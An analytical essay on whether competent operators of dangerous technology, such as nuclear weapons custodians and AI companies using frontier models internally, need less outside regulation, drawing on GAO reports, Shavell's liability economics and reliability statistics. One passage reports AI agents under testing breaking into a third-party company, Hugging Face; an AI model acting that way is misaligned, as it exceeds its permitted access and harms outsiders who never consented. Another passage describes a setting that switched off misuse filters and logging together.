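# Whether Responsible Control of Dangerous Technology Justifies Less Outside Regulation Than Public-Facing Systems Receive

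## The argument and the terms it depends on

Governments regulate dangerous technology partly according to who holds it. A company that sells a chatbot to the public in the European Union must follow the bloc's AI law, which a regulator can enforce. Officers who watch over a nuclear missile answer to their commanders, and no civilian agency licenses their work. An AI model that a company builds and keeps to itself may be subject to neither product rules nor a regulator, depending on where the company is and what it does with the model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has no plan to release an internal "Model 2" that appears to be more powerful than Mythos, its top model.

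US reactor law draws a similar line in its definitions. Any "Person" who runs a reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but Congress defined "Person" to exclude the Department of Energy and its contractors (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025). The Department of Defense is also excluded when the President so designates.

It can seem backwards that a chatbot gets closer outside scrutiny than a warhead. The usual defence is that the warhead is under more responsible control.

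### The argument in steps

Written out, that defence goes like this:

1. The operators of some dangerous systems are more competent than ordinary users.
2. They are also more accountable.
3. Outside regulation exists to make up for a lack of competence and accountability.
4. So these operators need less outside regulation.

An *operator* is a person or organisation that controls a dangerous system, such as a power company with a reactor. A *custodian* is an operator entrusted with nuclear weapons, and the term covers guards and missile mechanics as well as the officers who hold the launch keys. A *public-facing system* is a product or service open to people whom the provider has neither selected nor trained, such as a chatbot that anyone can open in a browser.

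*Competence* is the ability to run a system without error, and organisations produce it through selection, training and supervision. A launch officer who completes a practice countdown without missing a line has it. Someone can be competent in this sense and still have poor judgement about whether to launch, or about how much risk the whole enterprise should take.

*Accountability* is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can find out the facts and impose consequences. A reactor operator who skips a check is accountable if his supervisor can read the logbook and suspend him. Without the logbook, the operator still has a formal duty to explain himself, but it has little effect because his supervisor can't check his account.

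Whether operators are more competent and more accountable than ordinary users is a factual question, and evidence such as test scores, error rates, and records of dismissals and their causes can settle it for a given group. It is probably true of missile crews and of most research staff at an AI company, at least compared with a random member of the public. The claim that outside regulation exists to make up for bad users is a judgement about purpose, which no inspection result could establish. The conclusion depends on that judgement, because if regulators have any other job, an operator could be flawless at the controls and fully answerable to their superiors and still need a regulator.

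Lawmakers and officials have given regulators jobs beyond making up for unskilled users. The EU legislator's stated aim for its AI law is a high level of protection for public interests such as health, safety and fundamental rights, according to a recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. In the 1990s, a task force inside the US Energy Department studied the case for outside regulation of the department's own sites. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (1998) that the task force expected outside regulation to make the sites safer, increase public trust and end the conflict of interest in self-regulation. Having more skilled staff would not remove that conflict.

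The argument also errs in comparing operators with users, because the regulator of a public-facing system mostly binds the provider. It can hardly license everyone who types into a chatbot. The provider is the same expert company whether it sells its model or runs it only on its own machines, so its competence cannot explain why it needs a regulator in one case and not in the other. Only the users differ, so the argument can at best excuse a company from the safeguards it would use against strangers, such as filters that block dangerous requests. A defender can reply that a company has control over its employees that it will never have over the public. This is true, and it often makes relaxing those safeguards reasonable, but it doesn't settle who controls the company.

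Models used only inside a company may face less accountability than public-facing ones. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a product on sale attracts user reports and scrutiny from outside researchers, journalists and competitors, and that companies often fix problems once they are visible. A model kept inside the company attracts none of this. An employee who misuses it answers to the employer, but Kwon and Casper argue that the employer makes the larger decisions about it without external accountability. Their own evidence suggests this is slightly too strong, because California law already requires developers to submit confidential risk summaries on in-house use, although nobody independent verifies them.

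Several bodies have reasoned in roughly this way. In a 1981 letter printed in GAO's *Better Oversight Needed For Safety And Health Activities At DOE's Nuclear Facilities* (1982), the US Energy Department claimed to have "both the competence and the control necessary" to run its plants safely. EU legislators excluded military AI from the EU Artificial Intelligence Act because they considered international law "the more appropriate legal framework", a reason that relies on other rules more than on soldiers' skill. AI companies accept weaker safeguards on their own staff's use of AI because, in Kwon and Casper's words, the users are "employees rather than anonymous actors".

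### What "less formal regulation" can mean

People who say that expert operators need less formal regulation may mean any of three things, which are easy to confuse.

People who argue for less outside regulation may mean fewer rules. AI companies keep what researchers call "helpful-only" models, which are built to comply with any request, for in-house work. The public versions would refuse some of these requests.

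Or they may mean that the operator writes the rules. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets the conditions for releasing its models in its own *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is fairly demanding. A group of company leaders recommends safeguards, management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. These are *internal rules*, meaning binding safety rules that an organisation sets and enforces on itself, however strict they are. The term does not cover guidance that staff are free to ignore.

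Or they may mean that no outsider enforces the rules, whoever wrote them. *Outside regulation* means binding safety rules that a body independent of the operator sets and enforces. The standard example is the NRC, which licenses and inspects commercial reactors and can impose sanctions. An independent panel that can only make recommendations is not a regulator in this sense, and neither is an inspector with real powers who reports to the manager whose production he inspects. GAO (1988) lists independence first among its criteria for effective oversight of nuclear sites.

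An operator can write its own rules and still face outside enforcement. A legislature, for example, can require a company to write a safety plan and then fine it for breaking the plan. Nuclear custodians, by contrast, mostly lack outside oversight but work under internal rules so dense that few civilian workplaces have anything like them. The US Air Force, for instance, forbids any one person, however senior, to be alone with a nuclear weapon. The Energy Department's laboratories are in a similar position. The department asserts that its own safety standards mostly meet or exceed those for regulated facilities, according to GAO's *External Regulation Savings in Safety and Health Activities at DOE Science Laboratories* (2003).

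The Energy Department and GAO talked past each other on exactly this in the early 1980s. The department defended its safety record. GAO agreed that the record was good and replied that the record was not the issue, because the department's safety staff lacked the authority and independence to enforce its standards. It also doubted how much a clean record proves, and pointed to the accident at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania power station where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. (That example cuts both ways, it should be said, since the NRC did regulate Three Mile Island.)

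Anyone who defends an exemption has to specify whether it means fewer rules, rules written by the operators, or no outside oversight. Competence is a decent argument for fewer rules, just as a trained chemist needs fewer warning labels than a child with a chemistry set. It is also a fair argument for letting operators write the rules, because they know the technology. It is much harder to use competence to justify removing outside oversight, unless knowledge is all that outsiders would have contributed.

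### Whose risk it is

Accidents hurt different people, and the case for an exemption depends on which.

Some of the harm falls on people who work for the operator, such as a technician burned by leaking fuel or a contractor who handles plutonium. They took the job knowing roughly what the risks were, so their consent counts for something. But governments do not usually treat consent as enough. For example, they send safety inspectors to factories even though factory workers also choose their jobs.

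Other harm falls on users, such as someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice about a medicine. Much of ordinary product regulation is meant to protect them. A missile has no users in this sense, and the users of an in-house model are the company's own staff, so the argument for the exemption is at least right that this reason for regulating largely doesn't apply to either.

*Third parties* are people who bear the risk of a system without operating it, using it or agreeing to the risk. According to GAO's *Department of Energy Needs to Strengthen Its Independent Oversight of Nuclear Facilities* (2008), the Energy Department's contractors run over 200 "high-hazard" nuclear sites, where an accident could gravely harm the public as well as the staff. GAO found that Rocky Flats, one of the department's older plants, in Colorado, had operated for 29 years before it began studying whether to monitor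 milk for radiation. The people at the plant could accept a risk for themselves but had no standing to accept it for those who drank the milk.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others and had not agreed to be a target. OpenAI cited the incident in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) as one reason for strengthening its safeguards at every stage of training, well before there is a product to sell.

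A defender of the exemption for weapons might answer that third parties consent through their government when a legislature pays for a nuclear arsenal. This argument has some force, and it distinguishes a missile crew from a private company, which has no such authorisation from voters. But voters do not accept any particular standard of care for an arsenal by paying for it, and third parties in other countries have no vote.

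Third parties also bear a larger share of the harm as systems become more dangerous. OpenAI calls harm "severe" if it would kill or badly injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Harm on that scale would reach people outside the company. OpenAI partly concedes this in its own rules. When a system reaches the level of biological and chemical capability it calls High, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse to be ready before *external* deployment. At the level it calls Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the system.

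### Where AI fits the comparison less well

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models of its time, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview was in early 2026. *In-house use*, called "internal deployment" in the literature, is the use of a model only within the company that built it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies run their most advanced models in-house for weeks or months before any release, and that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

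An *approved user* is a customer or agency that, after checks on its identity and purpose, gets a model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the example of a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions from the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The argument from competence is harder to apply to approved users, because the provider does not train them and may know them only through checks done by someone else.

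Those checks can fail together. Anthropic later disclosed that roughly 50,000 contractors, vetted by outside vendors, had used its models for eleven months with the biological-weapons filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A setting meant only for in-house use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have let a reviewer notice. Anthropic's staff reviewed a sample of the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. Losing the filters and the logging to one setting is a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once, so their failures are not independent. This can happen to people as easily as to software. For example, two officers who check each other's work protect against less than they seem to if the same instructor taught them both the same mistake.

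The line between exempt and regulated systems is also less clear for AI than for nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, observe that nuclear programmes have a sharp distinction between civil and military use and that AI has no analogue. Claude Opus 4.6 was used inside Anthropic before it went on sale, much as the company's other frontier models were. An exemption for careful operators would therefore cover the same system that the law later treats as a product. It would apply when people know least about the system's risks and when, as Kwon and Casper note, the system may have access to company code and computers that no customer would get.

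## When an outside regulator does better than a trusted operator

Someone injured by a dangerous system can often sue whoever ran it. The threat of a lawsuit gives an operator a reason to be careful even if no inspector ever visits, so a defender of exemptions could say that courts already provide the accountability a regulator would add. The economist Steven Shavell (1983) worked out when that is right in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which compares two ways of controlling accidents. Under *liability*, an injurer pays for harm after it happens. Under regulation, an authority sets precautions in advance and enforces them whether or not anyone gets hurt.

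### Shavell's four conditions

Shavell, whose paper appeared in its final form in 1984, identified four conditions that decide which of the two does better:

- Who knows more about the risk. Liability lets operators choose their own precautions, which works well if they understand the danger better than officials do.
- Whether the injurer can pay. A company that could do more harm than it is worth has too little to lose.
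- Whether the injurer may escape suit. Victims may never learn who hurt them, or may each suffer too little to make a lawsuit worth the money.
- What each system costs to run. Lawyers cost money, and so do inspectors.

The argument from competence concerns only the operator's knowledge. Algebra from a companion paper shows why that isn't enough. In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, an operator spends x on care. The chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The best level of care for society is the x that minimises the total cost of care and expected harm:

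x + p(x) × h

But an operator with assets y, whom victims sue with probability q, will minimise its own costs instead:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm, h, and the operator's assets, y, because nobody can collect more than the operator has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion could cause $1 trillion of damage and has a 50% chance of being sued. It will take precautions as if an accident would cost $5 billion, which is 0.5% of the real harm.

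The operator in this model makes no mistakes and knows exactly how much danger it creates. It still spends too little on safety because other people suffer most of the harm, so making it more competent would not help.

The model describes organisations better than it describes officers. A defender can fairly object that missile crews do not weigh their care against the damages a court might award. Many people in such jobs want to do them well, and an accident might kill them too. But organisations with budgets usually decide how much to spend on new equipment and how many hours crews work.

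Regulators have a different weakness in the model. They cannot see how dangerous each operator is, so they set one standard for all, based on the average risk. Safer operators then take more care than they need to, and more dangerous ones take too little. Regulation therefore does better than liability when operators pose similar risks, or when they have few enough assets or a low enough chance of being sued.

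Shavell found that combining regulation with the threat of lawsuits is often best, because the regulator can set a lower standard and rely on that threat to make the more dangerous operators take more care than it requires. If the threat is weak enough, though, adding it to regulation achieves nothing.

### A kettle maker and a reactor operator

Take a company that makes electric kettles and a company that runs a nuclear reactor.

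A reactor's engineers and a kettle's maker both know their own technology better than most officials do, but kettle buyers know much less. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that customers who understood a product's risks would pay less for a dangerous one, which would give the maker a reason to make it safer even without legal pressure, but customers often don't understand those risks. The reactor has no such users, so its engineers' knowledge is a good reason for officials to leave them alone.

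An authority that oversees many plants can see hazards that one plant's engineers miss. *The Comparative Efficacy of Tort Law and Regulation* (Dewees, 1992) sets out Shavell's argument that an agency can gather facts about a pollutant once and use them in many places, more cheaply than separate courts can. The same holds for a type of valve that sticks in several reactors. In an extended version of Shavell's model, each operator knows its own circumstances, but only the regulator knows a hazard common to all of them. If operators underestimate that hazard, they take even less care.

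The operator's advantage in knowledge is smaller for AI. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) writes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. But he expects government regulation to adapt too slowly, and would rather have private bodies, authorised and overseen by a government, certify companies that volunteer. Certification would protect these companies from lawsuits over customers' misuse. That protection would attract a company with a public product, and Ball suggests that oversight could then cover its in-house models too. The protection would offer little to a company without customers.

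The two companies differ greatly in their ability to pay for harm. A kettle maker can compensate someone for a burned hand and would run out of money only if a great many kettles failed at once. A reactor accident could cost more than the operator owns, and US law also caps what the operator must pay. Lawyers call a party that cannot pay in full "judgment-proof", and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) notes that firms as well as individuals can be judgment-proof.

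A government with nuclear weapons can raise taxes to pay its victims, if it agrees to, but money does not compensate people who have died. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2012) argues that policy should emphasise prevention when money cannot make up for a loss.

Kettle accidents are also easier to bring to court because the victim knows which kettle burned him. The source of a reactor explosion would be easy to identify too, but the source of a slow leak would not. Even a kettle victim may not sue over a small injury. Shavell cites estimates that each dollar a victim receives through the courts costs a dollar or more in legal and other expenses.

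Courts have traditionally required victims to prove that the defendant more likely than not caused their injury. Dewees gives the example of a pollutant that raises the rate of lung cancer by a third. Only about a quarter of the lung cancers then come from the pollutant, so no single patient can meet the test, even though the polluter has certainly made many people ill. Radiation from a leaking plant could cause cancers that are just as hard to trace, and a nuclear war might leave no court to hear a claim.

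Policing a reactor through lawsuits costs less than paying inspectors every year. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell (2013) showed that lawsuits save money because courts examine behaviour only when harm occurs. The saving is large for a reactor and smaller for kettles, since thousands of small kettle accidents could lead to thousands of small suits. But relying on lawsuits means that outsiders might not look closely at the reactor's precautions until after a catastrophe.

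Shavell's conditions conflict for both the reactor and the kettle. The reactor operator's knowledge and the cost of inspectors favour trusting the operator, while its limited assets and its chance of escaping suit favour a regulator. The kettle roughly reverses this, since the maker can pay and is easy to find, but buyers are ignorant and small lawsuits are wasteful. In Shavell's model, low enough assets favour a regulator even when the operator understands its own risk perfectly. Shavell concluded that governments should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment.

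Viscusi and Zeckhauser would strengthen liability and move much of the responsibility for safety from government regulators to the parties that create the risk. They discuss the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, where BP was in charge and could have insisted on, and paid for, more prudent behaviour by its contractors. Their proposal is sensible for a company as rich as BP, whose victims can see what harmed them. It is much less convincing for an operator whose worst accident would bankrupt it.

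Even a careful operator may run a dangerous system too often. Under the *negligence* rule, which courts usually apply, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. An operator that takes proper care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to run its system less often. Shavell notes that this matters more as the expected harm grows. A careful AI company could therefore run many more dangerous experiments than it would if it had to pay for those accidents.

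### Where the law already relaxes its rules for experts

Several areas of US law do treat trained people more leniently, and they give the argument from competence its best legal support.

The California Supreme Court adopted the "sophisticated user" doctrine in product liability in *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008). William Keith Johnson, a certified air-conditioning technician, sued a manufacturer for failing to warn him that brazing its equipment's refrigerant lines, a repair that joins them with molten metal, can create a noxious gas. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2006), Johnson's evidence was mainly testimony that he and others had not known of the danger. An appeal court held that this made no difference because someone in his trade could reasonably be expected to know.

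The California Supreme Court agreed unanimously. As Duane Morris' *California Adopts "Sophisticated User" Defense* (2008) explains, a manufacturer is not liable for failing to warn a sophisticated user of a danger the user knew or should have known about. A warning would have told such a user nothing new, so its absence was not a legal cause of the injury.

This reasoning is sound for warnings, but it doesn't apply to much else. Sungaila and Mayer (2009), who were lawyers for the defence, report that Johnson went on to argue that he could still sue over a defective design. The doctrine applies to plaintiffs who should have known the risk, which would not include a tenant who breathed the gas in the next room.

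Under the "should have known" standard, the court inferred Johnson's knowledge from his trade and did not ask whether he actually had it. If that inference is wrong, the technician himself is harmed, but a similar mistake about someone controlling a nuclear weapon or a dangerous AI model might harm other people.

Government aircraft are a better precedent for the argument, because the outside regulator does exempt them from some rules. Most aircraft that US agencies fly on government business, such as firefighting or searching for missing people, count as "public aircraft". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation regulator, does not require the usual airworthiness certificates for them or the usual licences for their pilots. The agency that flies an aircraft decides whether the aircraft is fit to fly.

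The exemption is practical because fighter jets and firefighting planes do things that civil standards don't provide for, and the agencies have their own engineers and rules. But an agency generally loses the exemption if it flies the aircraft for commercial purposes. The crew is just as skilled on those flights, so the exemption depends on the purpose of the flight as well as the skill of the operator.

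People on the ground are only partly protected from crashes of public aircraft. The FAA's general traffic rules apply to these aircraft in shared airspace, and the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigates crashes of non-military ones. But nobody outside the operating agency has to certify that the aircraft are safe to fly. Congress has therefore accepted some risk to people on the ground, although a single crash can kill only a limited number of them.

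Radiation limits differ even more sharply between plant workers and the public. The NRC, which regulates US reactors, allows an adult worker at a licensed plant a dose of 50 millisieverts (mSv) a year. A sievert measures radiation by the harm it does to the body. The limit for a member of the public is 1 mSv a year from the plant's operations.

Skill has little to do with the difference, since radiation harms an expert's cells as much as anyone else's. Workers are adults who accept the risk in return for pay, and their employers must train them and track their doses. The public includes children and people who get nothing from the plant. The NRC's rule on pregnancy illustrates the role of consent. Once a worker declares in writing that she is pregnant, her employer must keep the dose to the foetus, which has not accepted the risk, within 5 mSv for the whole pregnancy.

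The higher limit covers people who work at the plant, not those who live beside it, and the NRC sets and enforces both limits. This supports different rules for experts, but not an exemption from the regulator.

### How much safer the dangerous system must be

Operators of dangerous systems are usually more reliable than the public, but their failures do more damage. An example with invented figures shows how much more reliable they need to be. One unit of harm is a burned hand. The expected harm per year is the number of uses per year, times the chance of failure per use, times the harm per failure.

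| | Public product | Dangerous system, equally reliable | Dangerous system, ten times as reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a year | 1 billion | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of failure per use | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Harm per failure | 1 unit | 1 million units | 1 million units |
| Expected failures a year | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Expected harm a year | 1,000 units | 10,000 units | 1,000 units |

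Each failure of the dangerous system is a million times worse than a failure of the public-facing product, but operators use the dangerous system only 100,000 times less often. They must therefore be ten times more reliable per operation just to keep expected harm no higher than the product's.

If the dangerous system ran 100 operations a year instead of 10,000, it could fail once in 100,000 operations and still match the product's expected annual harm, so its operators could be ten times less reliable. Rare use is therefore a real argument for leniency, and it doesn't depend on the operators' competence. But assuming a fixed harm of a million units favors the dangerous system. Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe catastrophes as "fat-tailed", meaning the worst ones can be far worse than the typical one.

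The case for regulation depends on how much harm a regulator could prevent and at what cost, so two systems that cause equal harm don't necessarily warrant equal regulation. Inspectors who cut failures by a tenth would prevent 100 units of harm a year from either system in the example. If the operators had already taken every worthwhile precaution, the inspectors would prevent none. This is the best version of the argument from competence, but it requires evidence that the operators have in fact taken those precautions.

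### What a clean record can prove

Operators often cite their safety record. If a system fails with probability p each time it operates, and failures are independent, the chance that it operates n times without a failure is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So after n operations without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

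To show in this way that the dangerous system fails no more than once in 10 million operations, its operators would need about 30 million operations without a failure. At 10,000 operations a year, that would take 3,000 years. The public product reaches 30 million uses in eleven days, and within a year its maker has about a thousand failures to learn from.

Fifty years without a failure in the dangerous system would cover 500,000 operations, enough to rule out only failure rates above about 6 in a million, or sixty times the target. A system that failed at ten times the target rate would still have about a 61% chance of running that long without a failure. GAO therefore had good reason to doubt how much the Energy Department's safety record proved.

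The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but staff leave and engineers replace parts, so some of the old record no longer applies. An AI company may replace its model within months.

A defender can fairly reply that nobody judges safety by accidents alone. Engineers can test parts of a system separately, as designers of nuclear weapons do when they work to a numerical limit on accidental detonation. Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail at once, and each fails once in 250 operations. If the failures are independent, all three fail together about once in 15.6 million operations, which is better than the target. By the rule of three, engineers can check each safeguard with about 750 failure-free tests, so a few thousand tests can replace 30 million operations of the whole system.

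The weak point in multiplying the safeguards' failure rates is the assumption that they fail independently. If a maintenance error disables all three safeguards once in a million operations, the system fails at least ten times too often. Tests of the separate parts would almost certainly miss this, because one extra failure in a million is too rare to notice when the normal rate is one in 250. Such common-cause failures are the main reason to distrust very small failure rates obtained by multiplication.

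Near misses can help reveal whether safeguards fail independently. If the three safeguards are independent, exactly two of them should fail together in about 48 of every million operations, or roughly once every two years. That would be about ten near misses in twenty years. If operators log forty in that time, the safeguards are either worse than the tests suggested or not independent. The operators can learn this within one career, without an accident.

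An outside regulator can't prove a failure rate of one in 10 million from a clean record either, and the rule of three doesn't show that inspectors would make the system safer. But it does mean that the case for an exemption has to rest on test results and near-miss logs, which the operator usually holds. Those logs may be incomplete, because employees may fear blame for reporting a near miss and managers may prefer a short list. Other people have good reason to rely on a log only if someone who doesn't work for the operator can check that it is complete.

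## How nuclear weapons crews are selected, trained and watched

Nobody has ever accidentally detonated a nuclear warhead or launched a nuclear weapon without authority, as Rowan noted in *A Perfect Record* (2015). But a clean record proves little about very rare failures, so the case that the custodians are competent depends mainly on how the armed forces choose, train and supervise them. The United States does much of this through the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), which covers submarine captains, missile mechanics and crane operators, but not the president, who can order a nuclear attack.

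### Getting into the programme, and out of it

The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sets out the rules. People in "critical" posts, such as missile crews and bomber pilots, can help to launch a weapon, or have both access to one and enough technical knowledge to tamper with it undetected. "Controlled" posts are for people with access but not that knowledge, such as crane operators, and for many of the armed guards. Cooks and clerks at the same base need no certification, and neither do backup guards who wait outside the restricted area.

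A *certifying official* decides whether to admit each candidate. This is someone in charge of the unit's nuclear work who sees the candidate often enough to judge them. The steps are:

1. Investigators check the candidate's background for a security clearance, and do so again every five years. Critical posts need Top Secret eligibility and controlled posts need Secret.
2. Medical staff read the candidate's health records. They have to examine the candidate only if the records are inadequate.
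3. The certifying official reads the personnel file and interviews the candidate in person.
4. The candidate takes a drug test and shows the potential to do the job well.

Some people who handle launch codes and orders must also take random lie-detector tests, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025).

Most of this screening tests whether a person is trustworthy and stable. Technical skill comes mainly from training, and candidates need only show potential for it before certification. The armed forces also want people with a "positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty", which is reasonable, though it may discourage candidates from admitting doubts.

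Evaluation continues for as long as someone holds the post. Certified people must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. They also agree to let officials see records of their lives off duty, including medical, police and credit records.

A certifying official who has doubts about someone can suspend them for up to three months and extend the suspension to a year. Suspension does not start the removal process, so a commander can use it for a good airman who is taking strong painkillers or has just lost a parent.

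*Decertification* removes a person from nuclear duties. The certifying official must give written reasons within 15 working days, and a more senior official reviews every case. The decision goes on the person's permanent record, although the head of the service can later approve a return. The certifying official must decertify a person on some grounds, such as drug dealing or ever having taken a drug that can cause flashbacks. Another of these grounds is the official's own loss of confidence in the person, which leaves much to the official's judgement.

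These rules are strict, but everyone who applies them works for the Defense Department. Inspectors from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which is also part of the department, visit units to assess the programme. Under the manual, the commander alone is accountable for deciding who is fit for duty.

Commanders also have to keep their crews staffed. Abrams (1986), in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, described an Air Force major who learned in 1969 that three men on nuclear security work had dangerous psychiatric problems but kept them on, testifying that he was short of staff. At an Army missile site, a company commander ignored a subordinate's request for a drug detection programme for three months because he knew he was unlikely to get replacements. Abrams, a physician at Stanford University, recommended that outside professionals, especially psychiatrists,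 monitor the crews, since commanders may be under the same stresses as the people they assess. The 2015 manual still makes commanders responsible for this monitoring.

### The Energy Department's programme

The Department of Energy, whose contractors build and dismantle the warheads, screens its own nuclear workers through the Human Reliability Program, which it created in 2004 by merging two older programmes. The department's *Human Reliability Program* (2002), which proposed the merger, describes both. One of them already required yearly reviews by a supervisor, medical staff, management and the department's security staff.

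The merged programme kept all of those reviews. This is an advantage over the military version, where a certifying official takes advice from doctors and others but makes the judgement himself. A security specialist who has never worked with an employee has less reason to make excuses for him, and doesn't have to find his replacement.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supervisory review*, a supervisor who removes someone must immediately stop their work and bar them from areas with nuclear material, even under escort, then notify the official who manages the programme within 24 hours. Employees who lose certification can ask for a hearing. The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2018) clarified the procedures and burden of proof for these hearings, but the office that hears the cases is also part of the department.

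Not every nuclear power has gone this far. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) reports that France gave its nuclear personnel a written psychological test and re-examined them twice a year, while Britain relied on the normal checks for military service. The argument that competent custodians need less outside regulation may therefore hold for one country but not for another.

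### How many people the programme removes

Abrams obtained the Defense Department's yearly figures for 1975 to 1990. In 1975 the programme covered 119,625 people, and officials decertified 5,128 of them, or 4.3%. The rate reached 5.0% in 1978 and had fallen to 2.9% by 1990, when officials decertified 1,900 of 66,510. Over the 16 years there were about 66,000 decertifications, for these reasons:

| Reason for decertification, 1975–1990 | Number | Share |
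|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20% |
| Court-martial, convictions or contempt for authority | 10,660 | 16% |
| Poor attitude or motivation | 10,132 | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 8% |

Negligence, the reason closest to ordinary incompetence, is the smallest group. This could mean that the crews were careful, or that commanders dealt with careless work in other ways.

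The programme has some effect, since officials found thousands of people a year with problems that might have mattered and took them off nuclear duty. But officials had earlier certified all of them as reliable. Some developed their problem after certification, so no entry check could have caught it, but others presumably had it all along.

The number of removals depends both on how many people are unsuitable and on how hard officials look for them, so the falling rate can't by itself show which of these changed. Abrams thought the main cause was the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the armed forces introduced in 1981, and drug use across the military did fall sharply. Supervisors could also have become less strict, although Abrams found no evidence of this.

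Abrams drew too much from the figures when he concluded that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time in 1990. That was the number removed over the whole year. The number serving at any moment would have been about 475 if each had served for three months before someone noticed a problem, or 3,800 if it took two years. Neither estimate includes people whom nobody caught. A poor attitude is also different from instability.

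His series ends in 1990, though the services must still report the same kind of figures to the Defense Department every year, by reason and region. Even a complete series would not show how many unsuitable people the programme misses. Abrams noted in 1986 that no independent evaluation of the programme was available, and that he could not tell whether the military had ever done one.

### Why a good check still misses people

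Dangerous people are rare, which makes them hard to find. Suppose that 10,000 people apply for nuclear duties and 10 of them are dangerous. Suppose also that a check catches 80% of dangerous people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

The check catches 8 of the 10. It also flags about 500 innocent people, so fewer than 2% of those it flags are dangerous. Among those who pass, about 1 in 4,750 is dangerous, compared with 1 in 1,000 before. That big improvement is a good reason to have the check, but it doesn't justify treating everyone who passes as safe.

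A second check, equally accurate and independent of the first, would cut the number missed from 2 to 0.4 on average. It would also flag about 475 more innocent people. With enough such checks, the armed forces would run out of crews, or commanders would start to ignore the flags.

The guards at Y-12, an Energy Department site in Tennessee that stores bomb-grade uranium, did something similar with alarms. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes how three protesters, one an 82-year-old nun, got through four layers of fences there in 2012. The protesters set off several detectors, but the guards had apparently tired of checking alarms because a new system had been producing ten times as many false ones as the old system.

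Bunn and Sagan, who study nuclear security, collected cases in which trusted employees harmed their organisations. They warn managers against assuming that background checks solve the problem. One reason is that people change. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear plant for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from it in 1992. Checks can also fail, as when Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie-detector tests. John Walker, who sold US Navy secrets to the Soviet Union for years, was certified under the Personnel Reliability Program, according to Abrams.

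The programme relies on colleagues to notice what the entry checks miss, but colleagues often keep quiet. In January 1990 a missile technician from the submarine base at Bangor, Washington, killed two crewmates and a shop clerk before killing himself. The Navy later learned that people around him knew he drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but none of this had reached his superiors. A year earlier, a young Marine who guarded weapons at Bangor had died by suicide after weeks of strange behaviour that nobody reported. Abrams notes that both men were certified, and that recent reviews had found nothing that might have disqualified them.

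Failures to report happen at civilian sites too. Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear power plants before police in Yemen arrested him in 2010 over alleged links to al-Qaeda. He had told union colleagues to "look out" if a holy war came, and apparently none of them reported it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversaw those plants, so having an outside regulator did not solve this problem either.

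Warning signs can look more obvious than they are. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the saboteurs had already worried a supervisor or colleague. The study began with known saboteurs and doesn't measure how many harmless employees had also worried someone. If 5% of harmless employees do, managers who investigate every report will face the same 500 innocent people as in the invented example.

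Crews' competence also varies with their working conditions. In the 1980s, missile crews spent up to a year of a four-year tour in underground launch centres, where boredom was a serious problem. Abrams reported that submarine crews lived on an 18-hour cycle that the human body can't adjust to, and that many suffered from insomnia and poor coordination. Interviewers might select excellent people without learning how they will perform after two months in these conditions.

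### The two-person rule

The armed forces don't rely on any one person being trustworthy. Under the *two-person rule*, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. When Abrams wrote, launching a land-based missile required four officers in two separate launch centres to act, and officers in any other centre of the squadron could send a command to stop the launch.

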